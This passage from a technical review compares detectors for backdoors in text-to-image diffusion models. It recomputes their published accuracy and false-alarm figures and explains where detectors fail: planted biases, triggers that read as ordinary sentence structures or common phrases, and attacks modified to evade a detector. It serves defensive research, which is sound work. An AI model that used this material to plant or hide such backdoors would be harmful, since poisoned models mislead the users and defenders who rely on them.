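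| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 98.04% | 94.59% | 82.76% | 4.00% | 60.00% | 36.00% |
| Personalisation, object | 97.78% | 62.96% | 82.76% | 0.00% | 51.85% | 28.00% |
| EvilEdit, object | 85.71% | 60.87% | 73.68% | 10.34% | 37.93% | 50.00% |
| BadT2I, object | 86.96% | 66.67% | 56.00% | 14.29% | 52.00% | 44.00% |
| BadT2I, patch | 90.57% | 68.85% | 50.00% | 16.00% | 60.00% | 50.00% |
| Rickrolling, style | 90.91% | 62.50% | 65.31% | 20.00% | 68.42% | 32.00% |
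| BadT2I, style | 85.71% | 70.97% | 38.10% | 28.00% | 60.00% | 36.00% |
| Average | 89.46% | 72.29% | 65.55% | 15.09% | 48.78% | 42.50% |

UFID's average overstates how well it detects the six backdoors that swap an object or add a patch or style. Its F1 on these is between 61% and 71%, and flagging every prompt would score about 67%. BlackMirror stays above 85% on all six, so looking for individual mismatches helps.

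BlackMirror raises more false alarms than the paper's text suggests. Li and colleagues claim rates below 5% for object-swapping attacks such as BadT2I and EvilEdit, but their table gives 14.29% for BadT2I and 10.34% for EvilEdit. Only Rickrolling's hidden prompt and the personalisation attack had rates below 5%. The average across attacks was 15.09%, or about one clean prompt in seven. NaviT2I, which they ran as a white-box reference, had a lower average F1 (87.1%) but fewer false alarms (9.3%).

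The highest rate, 28.12%, was on VillanDiffusion. The prompts in that test may partly explain this, since they describe crowded still lifes, such as an untouched slice of cheesecake on fine china with a latte beside it. Image generators often leave something out of a scene like this. If they leave out the same thing every time, BlackMirror cannot distinguish the omission from a backdoor.

All of these rates are imprecise because the tests were small. Li and colleagues describe 200 prompts for each backdoor, but BlackMirror's published percentages are all consistent with tests of 50. For BadT2I's object swap, they match 20 of 22 triggered prompts caught and 4 of 28 clean prompts flagged. One more false alarm would have raised the false-alarm rate by 3.6 percentage points. The split is probably uneven because Li and colleagues counted a triggered prompt as clean if the backdoor had failed to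 work on it. They checked this by asking a vision-language model, "Does the image contain [object]?" BlackMirror's second stage asks almost the same question, so if the same model answered both times, some of its mistakes would have gone unnoticed.

They also seem to have chosen the threshold on the test attacks, because their main results match those at 0.999 in their comparison of thresholds. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 lowered recall on BadT2I's object swap from about 90% to 50%.

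On a second set of targets, BlackMirror had a similar average F1 (88.49%) and a lower false-positive rate (10.96%). It did worst on a BadT2I backdoor that turns motorbikes into bikes, detecting only 52% of triggered prompts. Detectors that look for mismatches between prompt and image have less to find when the backdoor's target is close to what the prompt requested. BlackMirror's language model compares the object in the prompt with the one in the image and accepts synonyms, and "bike" can mean a motorbike.

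### When the prompt never mentioned the feature

*Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that makes the model draw a bald president wearing a red tie whenever a prompt contains both "president" and "writing". A user who asks for a president writing a letter still gets one. The prompt doesn't mention hair or ties, so these details can't contradict it in any single image.

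They counted how often each planted detail appeared in 6,000 images made from 300 varied prompts, with and without the backdoor:

| Words that activate the backdoor | Planted detail | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "president", "writing" | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 52.6 points |
| "Chinese", "eating" | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 24.9 points |
| "professor", "cinematic" | Female professor | 8.6% | 68.5% | 59.9 points |
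| "president", "writing" | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 36.7 points |
| "doctor", "reading" | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% | 62.6 points |
| "Einstein", "writing" | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 40.5 points |

They also measured how well the images matched their prompts using CLIPScore, a rescaled version of the similarity in the CLIP baseline. The backdoored and clean models differed by at most 0.1 on scores of about 20, so the CLIP baseline can't detect these backdoors. UFID hasn't been tested on them, but it would probably fail too, because a bald head and a tie leave the rest of the image free to vary, and UFID already fails when a backdoor swaps the main object.

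BlackMirror would have trouble at each stage. Its object branch relies on a list of objects, and baldness, age, sex and skin colour are not objects. A female professor matches "professor" as well as a male one does. The tie could appear as a new object, but a clean model presumably gives most presidents a tie too, so flagging every persistent tie would also flag clean models.

Einstein's top hat is the easiest case because the hat isn't in the prompt. MirrorMatch could find it, but MirrorVerify would probably then dismiss it. MirrorVerify deletes safe objects from the prompt on the assumption that they are unrelated to the trigger. Einstein counts as safe because he is in both the prompt and the picture, but his name is half of the trigger. Without his name, the hat should mostly disappear, and BlackMirror would treat it as a harmless accident.

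Even if the trigger survived, the hat would have to appear in all five new images. When Naseh and colleagues generated 1,000 images from a single prompt, the hat appeared in 74.3% of them. At that rate, the chance of it appearing in all five is about 23%. At the 47.4% they found across varied prompts, the chance is about 2%. Attackers also have a good reason to keep the rate down, since Naseh and colleagues point out that users are more likely to notice a bias that appears every time.

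GrainPS might do slightly better because it would pair the two halves of the trigger, "writing" and "president". But its score falls only if the combination moves far from the meaning of "president", and a bald president is still close to that meaning.

A mismatch with the prompt is therefore the wrong thing to look for. The evidence is in how often a detail appears compared with how often it should. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, build a detector on this comparison. They generate several images from a suspect prompt, have a vision-language model list details that appear unusually often, and keep a detail a if

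count(a) / (number of images) − P_expected(a) > 0.6,

provided that it appears at least three times. They report 91.6% detection accuracy on a benchmark of 17 backdoors of this type. But human annotators had picked out images that contained only the planted bias and removed ambiguous cases, so real use would be harder.

The threshold of 0.6 is too high for most of the backdoors in the table. If the clean model's rate serves as P_expected, only the doctor backdoor exceeds the threshold, by 2.6 points. Single prompts can give higher rates, and most of the six backdoors would probably exceed it on a prompt where they work nearly every time. The "Chinese" backdoor never could, because the clean model already draws an old person 43.9% of the time and even a rate of 100% would be only 56.1 points higher. A rule like this can't catch an attacker who exaggerates a bias the model already has.

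Someone also has to supply P_expected. A clean copy of the model would provide it, but a person who downloaded an altered model from a stranger may not have one. Using an ideal rate, such as equal numbers of male and female professors, would flag the clean model too, because only 8.6% of the professors it generates are women. Cai and colleagues say that OpenBias, a tool for finding biases without a fixed list, struggled with planted biases because it is designed for biases that models pick up naturally.

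*Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the attack, stresses that the images are hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the bias in advance. Detection is fairly easy for a defender who does. Suppose the defender generates ten images of Einstein writing and raises an alarm if at least three contain a top hat. At the rates in the table, and with independent images, this catches the backdoor 92% of the time and gives a false alarm on a clean model 2.7% of the time. But a defender who doesn't know to look for hats has to check beards, glasses, wallpaper and everything else the prompt left open. With 200 such details, each as rare as the hat, a clean model would cause more than five false alarms per prompt on average.

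## Triggers that read as ordinary language

Some attacks leave little for a detector to find in the prompt, just as a planted bias leaves little in the picture. Li and colleagues, who built SET, describe a shift from rare characters and invented words towards triggers that read naturally. Their main example is IBA, the sentence-structure attack. They report that it keeps a high success rate while leaving much weaker traces inside the model than older attacks do. EvilEdit can use a phrase as common as "beautiful cat" as its trigger.

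### Why no single word gives the trigger away

Many detectors look for one word that behaves unlike the rest. T2IShield assumes that a trigger word suppresses the other words, and NaviT2I masks one word at a time to find one with too much influence. IBA's triggers are sentence structures, which depend on all the words together and can survive even if every word is replaced. In their tests of DAA, Wang and colleagues list each IBA trigger as a sequence of parts of speech. The shortest is a preposition, a determiner, a noun, a verb and another noun. "On the beach sat tourists" fits this sequence and contains no odd word.

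NaviT2I illustrates the difficulty because it scores a prompt by dividing the highest value for any word by the average of the lower ones. The clean prompt in the earlier example had values of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, which gave a score of 1.29. If the trigger is the whole structure, masking any word might switch the backdoor off and triple all four values to 2.4, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.6. The score would still be 1.29, because the division cancels out an increase shared by all the words.

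Even a fixed sentence is harder to pin down than a word. Li and colleagues, the separate group behind NDDL, measured how often detectors identified every word of a trigger correctly:

| Detector | One-token trigger | Sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 86.8% | 73.8% |
| NaviT2I | 96.8% | 81.5% |
| NDDL | 98.8% | 89.2% |

Part of the drop occurs because a longer trigger has more words for a detector to miss. But the AUROC for locating trigger words also fell by 10 to 15 points. The trigger in this test was always the sentence "I like this photo.", so a defender who discovered it could search for it. The NDDL evaluation did not include IBA, which has no fixed text to search for.

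Natural triggers also cause problems for detectors calibrated on clean prompts, because the calibration set may contain the trigger by chance. A defender can be fairly sure that 1,000 ordinary captions contain no invisible characters, but some may mention a beautiful cat or happen to have the attacker's sentence structure. The detector will learn to treat these triggered prompts as normal. A few would probably do little harm, but a common sentence structure could contaminate more of the set.

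### Good rankings and weak decisions on IBA

Li and colleagues ran SET and six other detectors on IBA and on an EvilEdit backdoor triggered by "beautiful cat". Half of the prompts contained a trigger, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Detector | IBA, AUROC | IBA, accuracy | EvilEdit, AUROC | EvilEdit, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SET | 92.9% | 64.9% | 83.4% | 65.1% |
| DAA-S | 78.3% | 48.6% | 76.6% | 65.0% |
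| DAA-I | 72.1% | 46.8% | 79.1% | 73.1% |
| NaviT2I | 54.9% | 52.1% | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| FTT | 40.9% | 40.1% | 36.3% | 42.4% |
| UFID | 13.7% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 51.8% |
| CDA | 5.5% | 49.2% | 45.0% | 49.7% |

NaviT2I's AUROC was at least 99.5% on each of the three attacks in this test that use a fixed character or word, but close to chance on IBA. SET ranked IBA prompts far better than any other detector did, but its decisions were only about 15 points better than guessing.

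With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, accuracy is (1 + r − f)/2, where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. SET's accuracy of 64.9% on IBA therefore means that r was 29.8 points higher than f. Given that gap, its AUROC of 92.9% means that SET either caught at most 42% of the triggered prompts or flagged at least 58% of the clean ones. The first is much more likely, because its accuracy on Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I implies that it flagged no more than about 6% of clean prompts there. If the same was true on IBA, SET caught roughly a third of the triggered prompts.

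A looser threshold would probably help a lot. If the scores of clean and IBA prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of clean prompts would catch about two thirds of the IBA prompts. A defender could set this threshold using clean prompts alone. SET's learned radius seems stricter than that, and a defender without triggered prompts to test can't tell that it misses more of them as a result.

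DAA-S did worse than guessing despite an AUROC of 78.3%, so it must have flagged a slightly larger share of clean prompts than of triggered ones. Similarly, in the DAA paper's tests on IBA, FTT ranked the prompts well but caught almost none of the triggered ones.

SET's result is also weaker evidence about unseen attacks than it looks. Li and colleagues used Rickrolling and IBA as their examples when they first described how triggered prompts respond to scaled attention. Their plot of the effect also includes VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, but not EvilEdit, the attack on which SET later had its lowest AUROC.

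### Scores that point the wrong way

CDA's AUROC of 5.5%, the lowest in the table, means that it nearly always ranked IBA prompts as *less* suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its score would give 94.5%, which is better than SET, and reversing UFID's would give 86.3%.

Li and colleagues warn that the direction of SET's own signal depends on the attack. A defender who doesn't know the direction could flag both unusually high and unusually low scores. If we again assume that scores follow bell curves, a version of CDA that flagged 2.5% of clean prompts at each end would catch about 62% of the IBA prompts. But each end would have a stricter threshold, so the detector would catch fewer prompts from attacks that shift the score in the expected direction.

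But these reversed scores may have little to do with the backdoor. A tester can add a Cyrillic letter to any caption, but when the trigger is a sentence structure, the tester has to rewrite the caption or find another one. Li and colleagues explain how they made the triggered prompts for the other four attacks but not for IBA. If the IBA prompts were longer than the clean captions, or built very differently, their attention maps could differ even in an unaltered model. Running the same prompts through a clean copy of Stable Diffusion would show how much of the difference comes from the prompts alone.

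UFID may also have scored low because some of the random phrases it appends break the sentence structure that triggers the backdoor. Some images in the batch would then show the attacker's scene and others the user's, so they would be less alike than the images in a clean batch. However, UFID also scored below 50% on Rickrolling and BadT2I in this test, so the problem may be more general.

### When the trigger is an everyday phrase

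The trigger "beautiful cat" is a common phrase made of common words. SET again had the best AUROC but classified prompts poorly once a threshold was applied. DAA-I had a slightly lower AUROC but classified 73.1% of prompts correctly, presumably because Wang and colleagues had fitted its threshold partly on EvilEdit.

A looser threshold would help SET less here than on IBA. Under the same bell-curve assumption, flagging 5% of clean prompts would catch only about 39% of triggered ones, and SET's accuracy suggests that it already caught around a third. Most of the weakness is therefore in the score rather than the threshold. The real detection rate may be even lower, because the clean and triggered prompts differ in topic.

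It's hard to tell how much the ordinary wording contributes. In the DAA paper, EvilEdit's triggers are odd strings such as "tq dog" and "bq teacher". FTT, CDA, UFID and DAA-S scored 4 to 21 AUROC points higher on those than on "beautiful cat", while DAA-I scored slightly lower. The two tests also differ in their prompts and targets. The NDDL group reports an AUROC of 95.5% for NaviT2I on "beautiful cat", compared with 70.8% in SET's test, so the same phrase can appear easy or hard to detect.

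Detectors can also miss backdoors triggered by rare words. In *Awakening the Hydra* (May 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from DAA's, ran T2IShield and DAA at their default settings on backdoors that use rare words to swap one concept for another. On prompts from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, F1 was 8.2% for FTT, 16.6% for CDA, 30.8% for DAA-I and 20.4% for DAA-S, and the scores on COCO were only slightly higher. Ordinary wording can't explain these failures, because the triggers were rare words. A more likely explanation is that the backdoor changes one object and leaves the effect of the other words intact, as EvilEdit does, although badly placed thresholds could also produce such low F1 scores.

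### What a detector could still measure

A natural trigger still has to change what the model draws, so detectors that measure this change over the whole prompt have an advantage on IBA. SET records how the combined output of the cross-attention layers moves, and DAA follows the end marker, where the encoder summarises the sentence. These detectors took the top three places on IBA in SET's test. NaviT2I, FTT and CDA, which compare words with one another, did much worse. FTT's high AUROC in the DAA paper doesn't fit this pattern, so the pattern needs testing on more than one set of prompts.

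Detectors can also look for a mismatch between the prompt and the finished picture, without knowing which part of the sentence caused it. IBA creates such a mismatch by replacing the whole scene. BlackMirror, the black-box detector from Li and colleagues (a third group), deletes from the prompt only the objects that also appear in the picture. An unrelated scene shares few objects with the prompt, so most of the sentence should remain intact and the backdoor should keep working. BlackMirror therefore looks well suited to detecting IBA, but its published tests don't include that attack.

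For attacks on the text encoder, a defender might also compare the suspect encoder with the original, which is public for Stable Diffusion 1.4. An attacker who wants clean prompts to work normally has to keep their encodings close to the original ones, while changing the encodings of triggered prompts. A large gap between the two encoders' outputs for the same prompt would therefore be suspicious, whatever form the trigger took. This requires knowing which encoder the model started from, and honest fine-tuning could also widen the gap. The comparison would not detect EvilEdit, which leaves the text encoder unchanged.

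### Attackers who know the detector, and authors who know the attack

Wang and colleagues modified EvilEdit to evade DAA. The change lowered AUROC by about four points for DAA-I and about three for DAA-S, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 56%.

The AUROCs cover only successful attacks, so the two effects need to be combined. If DAA-S's scores follow bell curves and its threshold flags 5% of clean prompts, the original backdoor would produce the attacker's target undetected on about 44% of triggered prompts, and the modified one on about 35%. Modifying the backdoor to evade the detector would therefore leave the attacker worse off. Wang and colleagues report no similar test with a sentence-structure trigger.

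Zhongqi Wang, Jie Zhang, Shiguang Shan and Xilin Chen wrote the papers on T2IShield, DAA and IBA. This gave DAA some advantages, because they understood IBA in detail and had examples of it while choosing DAA's settings. They had also designed IBA to get past earlier detectors, so it was not a neutral test for comparing DAA with T2IShield and UFID.

The results don't suggest that they biased the comparison much, at least in AUROC, because FTT came within four points of DAA-S on IBA in their own test. They also exposed a weakness in their own work by publishing an attack meant to defeat T2IShield. Security researchers often work on both attacks and defences, since building a detector helps them see how it might fail.

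SET, which comes from outside this group, reports an AUROC of 78.3% for DAA-S on IBA, compared with 97.54% in the DAA paper. DAA-S also scored 17 points lower in SET than in the DAA paper on VillanDiffusion, which other researchers designed, and 36 points higher on BadT2I. The two test sets evidently differ in ways that affect every attack, so the gap on IBA need not mean that the group's detector had an advantage on the group's own attack. The SET researchers also had an interest in promoting their own detector.

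The narrow evidence is a bigger concern than the shared authorship. All of these results on sentence-structure triggers come from one attack method, IBA, and only the DAA and SET papers report them. The main tests of NaviT2I, GrainPS, TNC-Detect, BlackMirror and NDDL do not include IBA.

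## Different prompts, models and test sets

A detector can also fail on the same attack when the type of prompt, the generation settings or the image model changes. A few researchers have tested this directly, usually by changing one or two conditions at a time. Comparing results across papers that ran the same detectors on the same attack families is a harsher test, because many conditions change at once.

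### DAA with other step counts, lengths and models

Wang and colleagues first varied the number of denoising steps, testing every attack family at 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps. DAA-S's F1 and AUROC barely changed, and DAA-I's changed slightly more. If DAA-S's window stayed at six steps, it covered 60% of the shortest run and 3% of the longest, which would suggest that the signal lasts for much of the generation process.

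Wang and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length only on the Rickrolling attack. They sorted prompts into four bands by length, with the shortest under 20 tokens and the longest between 60 and 77. The text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. DAA-S scored above 95% on both F1 and AUROC in every band, and both DAA variants came close to 100% on the longest prompts. The improvement surprised them, and they speculate that a trigger in a long prompt has to influence the other tokens more strongly, which leaves a clearer trace.

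Their removal of failed attacks may also explain why detection improves with prompt length. *PEPPER* (2025), which proposes rewriting prompts to disable triggers, describes backdoors as less effective in long, detailed prompts. Suppose a backdoor works on 95 of 100 short prompts but only 60 of 100 long ones. The test then keeps the 60 long prompts on which the trigger was strong enough to work and discards the 40 on which it was weaker. Detection would improve with length even if length had no effect on how visible a given trigger was. Attack success rates for each length band would help to distinguish the two explanations.

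Wang and colleagues fitted DAA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the base-model test, which also used only the Rickrolling attack. They then moved the backdoored text encoder into version 1.5 and Realistic Vision 6 without refitting the detector. DAA-S stayed above 90% and DAA-I above 80% on all three models. They attribute a slight drop on Realistic Vision to that model's extensive fine-tuning. This is one of the few tests in which a threshold fitted on one model is applied to another.

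It is still a fairly easy test, because all three models have the same architecture and use an identical encoder, so the trigger reaches the denoiser in the same encoded form. Because EvilEdit plants its backdoor in the denoiser's weights, moving to a new base model would mean planting a new backdoor, so both the clean model and the attack would change.

### NaviT2I on Flickr captions and Stable Diffusion 1.5

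Zhai et al. planted the same eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and replaced MS-COCO captions with captions from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, but kept NaviT2I's old threshold. EvilEdit and the personalisation attack need prompts that mention particular objects, so only the model changed for those two.

| Backdoor | AUROC, original test | AUROC, new test | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, new test |
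|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 99.9% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| Rickrolling, added style | 99.8% | 99.6% | 91.8% | 83.3% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | 97.0% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | 89.7% | 95.1% | 79.2% | 86.4% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | 98.9% | 99.4% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
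| Personalisation, "* car" | 99.8% | 99.7% | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 85.5% | 84.5% | 71.7% | 70.9% |
| Average | 96.3% | 97.0% | 89.3% | 88.3% |

The averages barely change, which is good evidence that the score still works with new captions and a closely related model. The threshold works less consistently. On Rickrolling's style backdoor, NaviT2I still ranked prompts almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell by 8.5 points. If the errors were false alarms, which seems likely with such a low threshold, the share of clean prompts it flagged rose from about 16% to about 33%.

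Longer captions may be part of the reason. NaviT2I divides the highest value for any word by a typical value, and the Flickr captions have about ten words worth masking, compared with about six in MS-COCO. The highest of ten values tends to be higher than the highest of six (on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.27, if the values are normally distributed). This would move clean scores closer to the threshold even though the model hadn't changed. But caption length can't be the full explanation, because accuracy rose on "kitty" and on the sentence trigger.

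Zhai et al. compared NaviT2I's settings on the same eight backdoors as in the main test, so none of those attacks was fully held out. The choice of settings made little difference. Four ways of computing the typical value gave average AUROCs between 96.0% and 96.3%. When the multiplier that sets the threshold was 1.5, average accuracy was 88.3%, against 89.3% at the chosen 1.2. The paper prints 77.0% for 1.5, but that average leaves out one of the eight results, apparently because of a typing error.

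### NDDL: learning how generation normally proceeds

Most detectors look for one symptom, such as similar attention maps or an end marker that changes slowly. In a September 2026 paper, Li and colleagues argue that this limits them, because different attacks leave different traces. Their detector, NDDL, learns how several internal quantities normally change from one denoising step to the next and flags any large deviation as suspicious. It needs white-box access and a set of clean prompts.

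At every step t, NDDL records three things and reduces them to a short list of numbers, r_t:

| What NDDL records | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Attention in the earliest cross-attention layer | How widely attention spreads over the tokens; how complex the maps are; each token's average share; how much the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism, differ |
| The compressed image | The size of each channel; its change since the last step; how much that change has itself changed; its energy at low, middle and high frequencies |
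| The predicted noise | The size and variance of each channel; its change since the last step; its energy at the same three frequencies |

With the eight heads, 77 token positions and four channels of Stable Diffusion 1.5, this comes to 142 numbers per step. Detection then has four stages:

1. Rescale each number using its median and typical deviation on clean prompts. Divide each of the three groups by the square root of its length, so that the 94 attention numbers don't swamp the rest.
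2. Train a small neural network G on clean prompts to predict the next change. The predicted next state is r̂_{t+1} = r_t + G(r_t, t).
3. For a new prompt, compute the prediction error at each step, E_t = ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖² / d, where d is the length of the list.
4. Average the errors within short windows of steps, take the highest average as the score, and flag the prompt if it exceeds a threshold set from clean prompts.

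The windows keep a brief disturbance from being averaged out. If a 50-step run has ten five-step windows, with an error of 0.02 in nine of them and 0.08 in the other, the average over the whole run is 0.026. That is hardly more than a clean prompt's 0.02, but the error in the highest window is four times the clean prompt's.

Li and colleagues support the method with a short argument. Let F_t be the normal rule for moving from one state to the next, and suppose that a backdoor adds a disturbance δ_t:

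r_{t+1} = F_t(r_t) + δ_t.

If the network's prediction is always within η_t of the normal rule, the error, measured as an unsquared distance, is at most η_t on a clean prompt and at least ‖δ_t‖ − η_t on a triggered prompt. The two ranges cannot overlap if ‖δ_t‖ is more than twice η_t.

The argument assumes that the network, which trains only on clean states, is equally accurate on the states that triggered prompts pass through. It also doesn't show that backdoors cause large disturbances. Rickrolling is a difficult case, as it may be for TNC-Detect, because the attack leaves the denoiser unchanged and gives it a close imitation of an ordinary prompt's encoding. If the imitation were perfect, δ_t would be zero throughout. NDDL still detects Rickrolling well, so it must be responding to imperfections in the imitation or to some other difference between triggered and clean prompts.

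A second result limits how far a triggered run can drift from a clean one:

‖e_{t+1}‖ ≤ L_t‖e_t‖ + ‖δ_t‖,

where e_t is the gap between the two runs and L_t measures how strongly the normal rule can stretch a gap. This is an upper limit, so it allows deviations to build up but doesn't show that they do. If L_t is below 1, old deviations shrink.

### NDDL on three kinds of image model

Li and colleagues tested NDDL on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. Two of the attacks, MasqLoRA and STEBA, are newer than those in the usual comparisons. MasqLoRA hides a backdoor in a LoRA add-on, and STEBA needs fewer resources to plant one. The researchers who designed STEBA also built STEDF, the strongest rival detector in the test.

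| Attack | NDDL, SD 1.5 | STEDF, SD 1.5 | NaviT2I, SD 1.5 | NDDL, SDXL | STEDF, SDXL | NaviT2I, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.2% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 92.9% |
| EvilEdit | 98.6% | 98.1% | 95.5% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| MasqLoRA | 98.3% | 97.7% | 91.8% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| Rickrolling | 98.1% | 96.6% | 89.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 84.9% |
| STEBA | 97.0% | 89.6% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 83.1% | 71.6% |

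These are AUROCs, and NDDL's never fall below 97%. On the first four attacks, NDDL is at most about two points ahead of STEDF and sometimes slightly behind, but it has a clear advantage on STEBA.

Li and colleagues compared NDDL's design options only on BadT2I, so the results on the other four attacks are better evidence of generalisation than if all five had guided the design. NDDL needed all three recorded quantities to reach an AUROC of 99.2%. Single quantities gave between 59.5% and 62.9%, and pairs gave between 70.9% and 88.8%. Changing the sampler, the rule for removing noise at each step, made little difference, with four samplers giving between 97.0% and 99.2%.

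Detection was best in the middle of generation, from step 16 to step 30, and worst in the first 15 steps. NaviT2I, DAA and SET all measure within the first few steps, so the best steps to use evidently depend on what a detector measures.

NDDL's AUROCs are hard to compare with those in other papers because they are unusually close to its accuracy figures. The two are within two points of each other in all 50 results on these two models, which cover five detectors and five attacks. For example, T2IShield's AUROC on EvilEdit was 85.8% and its reported accuracy was 85.3%. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would correspond to an accuracy of about 78% at the best threshold. An AUROC computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores equals the accuracy when the two groups are the same size. Something similar may have happened here, although the small differences mean that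 this can't be the exact explanation.

Two further tests used diffusion transformers. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Li and colleagues tried only Rickrolling:

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 3.5, AUROC | Stable Diffusion 3.5, accuracy | PixArt-α, AUROC | PixArt-α, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDDL | 92.7% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| NaviT2I | 82.5% | 83.8% | 87.0% | 85.5% |
| UFID | 40.1% | 42.2% | 50.6% | 52.5% |

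On Stable Diffusion 3.5, NDDL scored about five points lower on Rickrolling than it did on version 1.5, and NaviT2I scored nearly seven points lower. The approach therefore works on transformers, at least for this backdoor. But Li and colleagues had to record a different kind of attention on version 3.5, which handles text and image together, and NDDL's network is trained on clean runs of the model it protects. They therefore tested a method that is set up separately for each model, whereas Wang and colleagues moved a finished detector between models.

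### The same detectors in two papers

The DAA and SET papers both tested FTT, CDA, UFID and the two versions of DAA against Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, EvilEdit, IBA and BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.4. This overlap suggests that their results should be similar. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Detector | Whose test | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | EvilEdit | IBA | BadT2I | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
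| FTT | DAA's | 99.98% | 88.91% | 57.06% | 94.12% | 59.86% | 79.99% |
| FTT | SET's | 99.9% | 73.3% | 36.3% | 40.9% | 72.3% | 64.5% |
| CDA | DAA's | 99.57% | 95.80% | 64.45% | 81.46% | 50.27% | 78.31% |
| CDA | SET's | 99.9% | 96.1% | 45.0% | 5.5% | 99.8% | 69.3% |
| UFID | DAA's | 98.32% | 99.36% | 53.13% | 65.59% | 70.12% | 77.30% |
| UFID | SET's | 37.4% | 99.9% | 49.0% | 13.7% | 28.7% | 45.7% |
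| DAA-I | DAA's | 98.14% | 99.20% | 78.07% | 95.11% | 60.35% | 86.17% |
| DAA-I | SET's | 84.0% | 74.8% | 79.1% | 72.1% | 87.6% | 79.5% |
| DAA-S | DAA's | 99.80% | 99.49% | 80.19% | 97.54% | 61.26% | 87.67% |
| DAA-S | SET's | 96.0% | 82.0% | 76.6% | 78.3% | 97.3% | 86.0% |

Eight of the 25 pairs differ by at most five points. They include FTT and CDA on Rickrolling, CDA and UFID on VillanDiffusion, and both versions of DAA on EvilEdit. Eleven pairs differ by more than 20 points, and the average difference is 23 points.

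DAA-S's averages in the DAA and SET papers are less than two points apart, but they hide differences on individual attacks. A large gain on BadT2I offsets losses on IBA and VillanDiffusion. On BadT2I, UFID is the best of the five detectors in the DAA paper and the worst in the SET paper, so anyone choosing a detector for that attack would reach opposite conclusions from the two papers.

FTT helps to narrow down the cause. It computes its score with a fixed formula, so its AUROC doesn't depend on detector training data or a threshold. Yet its reported AUROCs on IBA differ by 53 points. Unless one group made a coding error, the difference must come from the backdoored models, the prompts or the generation settings.

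### Triggers and targets

The same attack name can refer to different backdoors. Wang and colleagues tested a version of BadT2I that swaps objects, such as a dog for a cat. Li and colleagues, who built SET, describe BadT2I as an attack that isn't tied to particular text, and they insert its trigger into random captions. An object swap needs a prompt that mentions the object, so Li and colleagues presumably used a version that adds a patch or a style.

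That may explain some of the gap, but probably not CDA's rise from 50.27% to 99.8%. Zhai et al. tested a BadT2I patch backdoor with an invisible-character trigger, also on MS-COCO captions and Stable Diffusion 1.4. FTT, CDA and UFID all scored 62.1% or lower. If SET's test used the same kind of backdoor, the target can't explain why CDA did so much better there.

For UFID, the type of target should matter a great deal. Li and colleagues, who built BlackMirror, found that images from variations on a triggered prompt stayed alike with a fixed-image backdoor but scattered with an object swap. A natural guess is that SET's test used Rickrolling's milder version, which changes only the style or another attribute. Results from Zhai et al.'s Flickr test make it possible to check:

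| Rickrolling test | FTT | CDA | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai et al., hidden prompt | 98.8% | 96.8% | 66.8% |
| Zhai et al., added style | 55.5% | 73.0% | 44.7% |
| DAA's test, hidden prompt | 99.98% | 99.57% | 98.32% |
| SET's test | 99.9% | 99.9% | 37.4% |

SET's figure for UFID resembles the one for the style version, but its figures for FTT and CDA resemble those for the hidden-prompt version. The guess that SET tested the style version therefore resolves the disagreement over UFID but creates new ones over FTT and CDA.

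UFID's settings may differ too. Wang and colleagues generated 15 images per prompt, while Zhai et al. list 200 denoising steps per prompt for UFID, enough for only four images. Fewer images make the score noisier, and noise pulls a useful score's AUROC towards 50% but not below it. Having fewer images might therefore explain Zhai et al.'s 66.8% but not SET's 37.4%.

One sentence structure in the DAA collection is a five-word clause, and another is a long string of nouns separated by commas. The two would probably produce different attention maps even in a clean model, so a detector's result on one structure may be weak evidence of how it performs on another.

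### Prompt sources and failed attacks

The two groups also used prompts of different lengths. Li and colleagues used MS-COCO captions, which are usually a single short sentence, while the Rickrolling prompts in DAA's length test ranged up to the encoder's limit. Since DAA did better on long prompts, shorter ones could explain why DAA-S fell from 99.80% to 96.0% on Rickrolling. That result is consistent with the length test, where DAA-S stayed above 95% on the shortest prompts. Length is a poor explanation for UFID's fall on the same attack, because UFID's random phrase makes up more of a short prompt and so should vary the clean images more, making the triggered ones easier to pick out.

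Another difference is that Wang and colleagues discarded triggered prompts on which the backdoor failed. Li and colleagues describe no such step. If they kept the failures, their scores should be lower, and a simple formula shows by how much. Suppose that a share q of the triggered prompts fail and that those prompts score just like clean ones. If the detector's AUROC on successful attacks is A, the measured AUROC is

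(1 − q)A + 0.5q.

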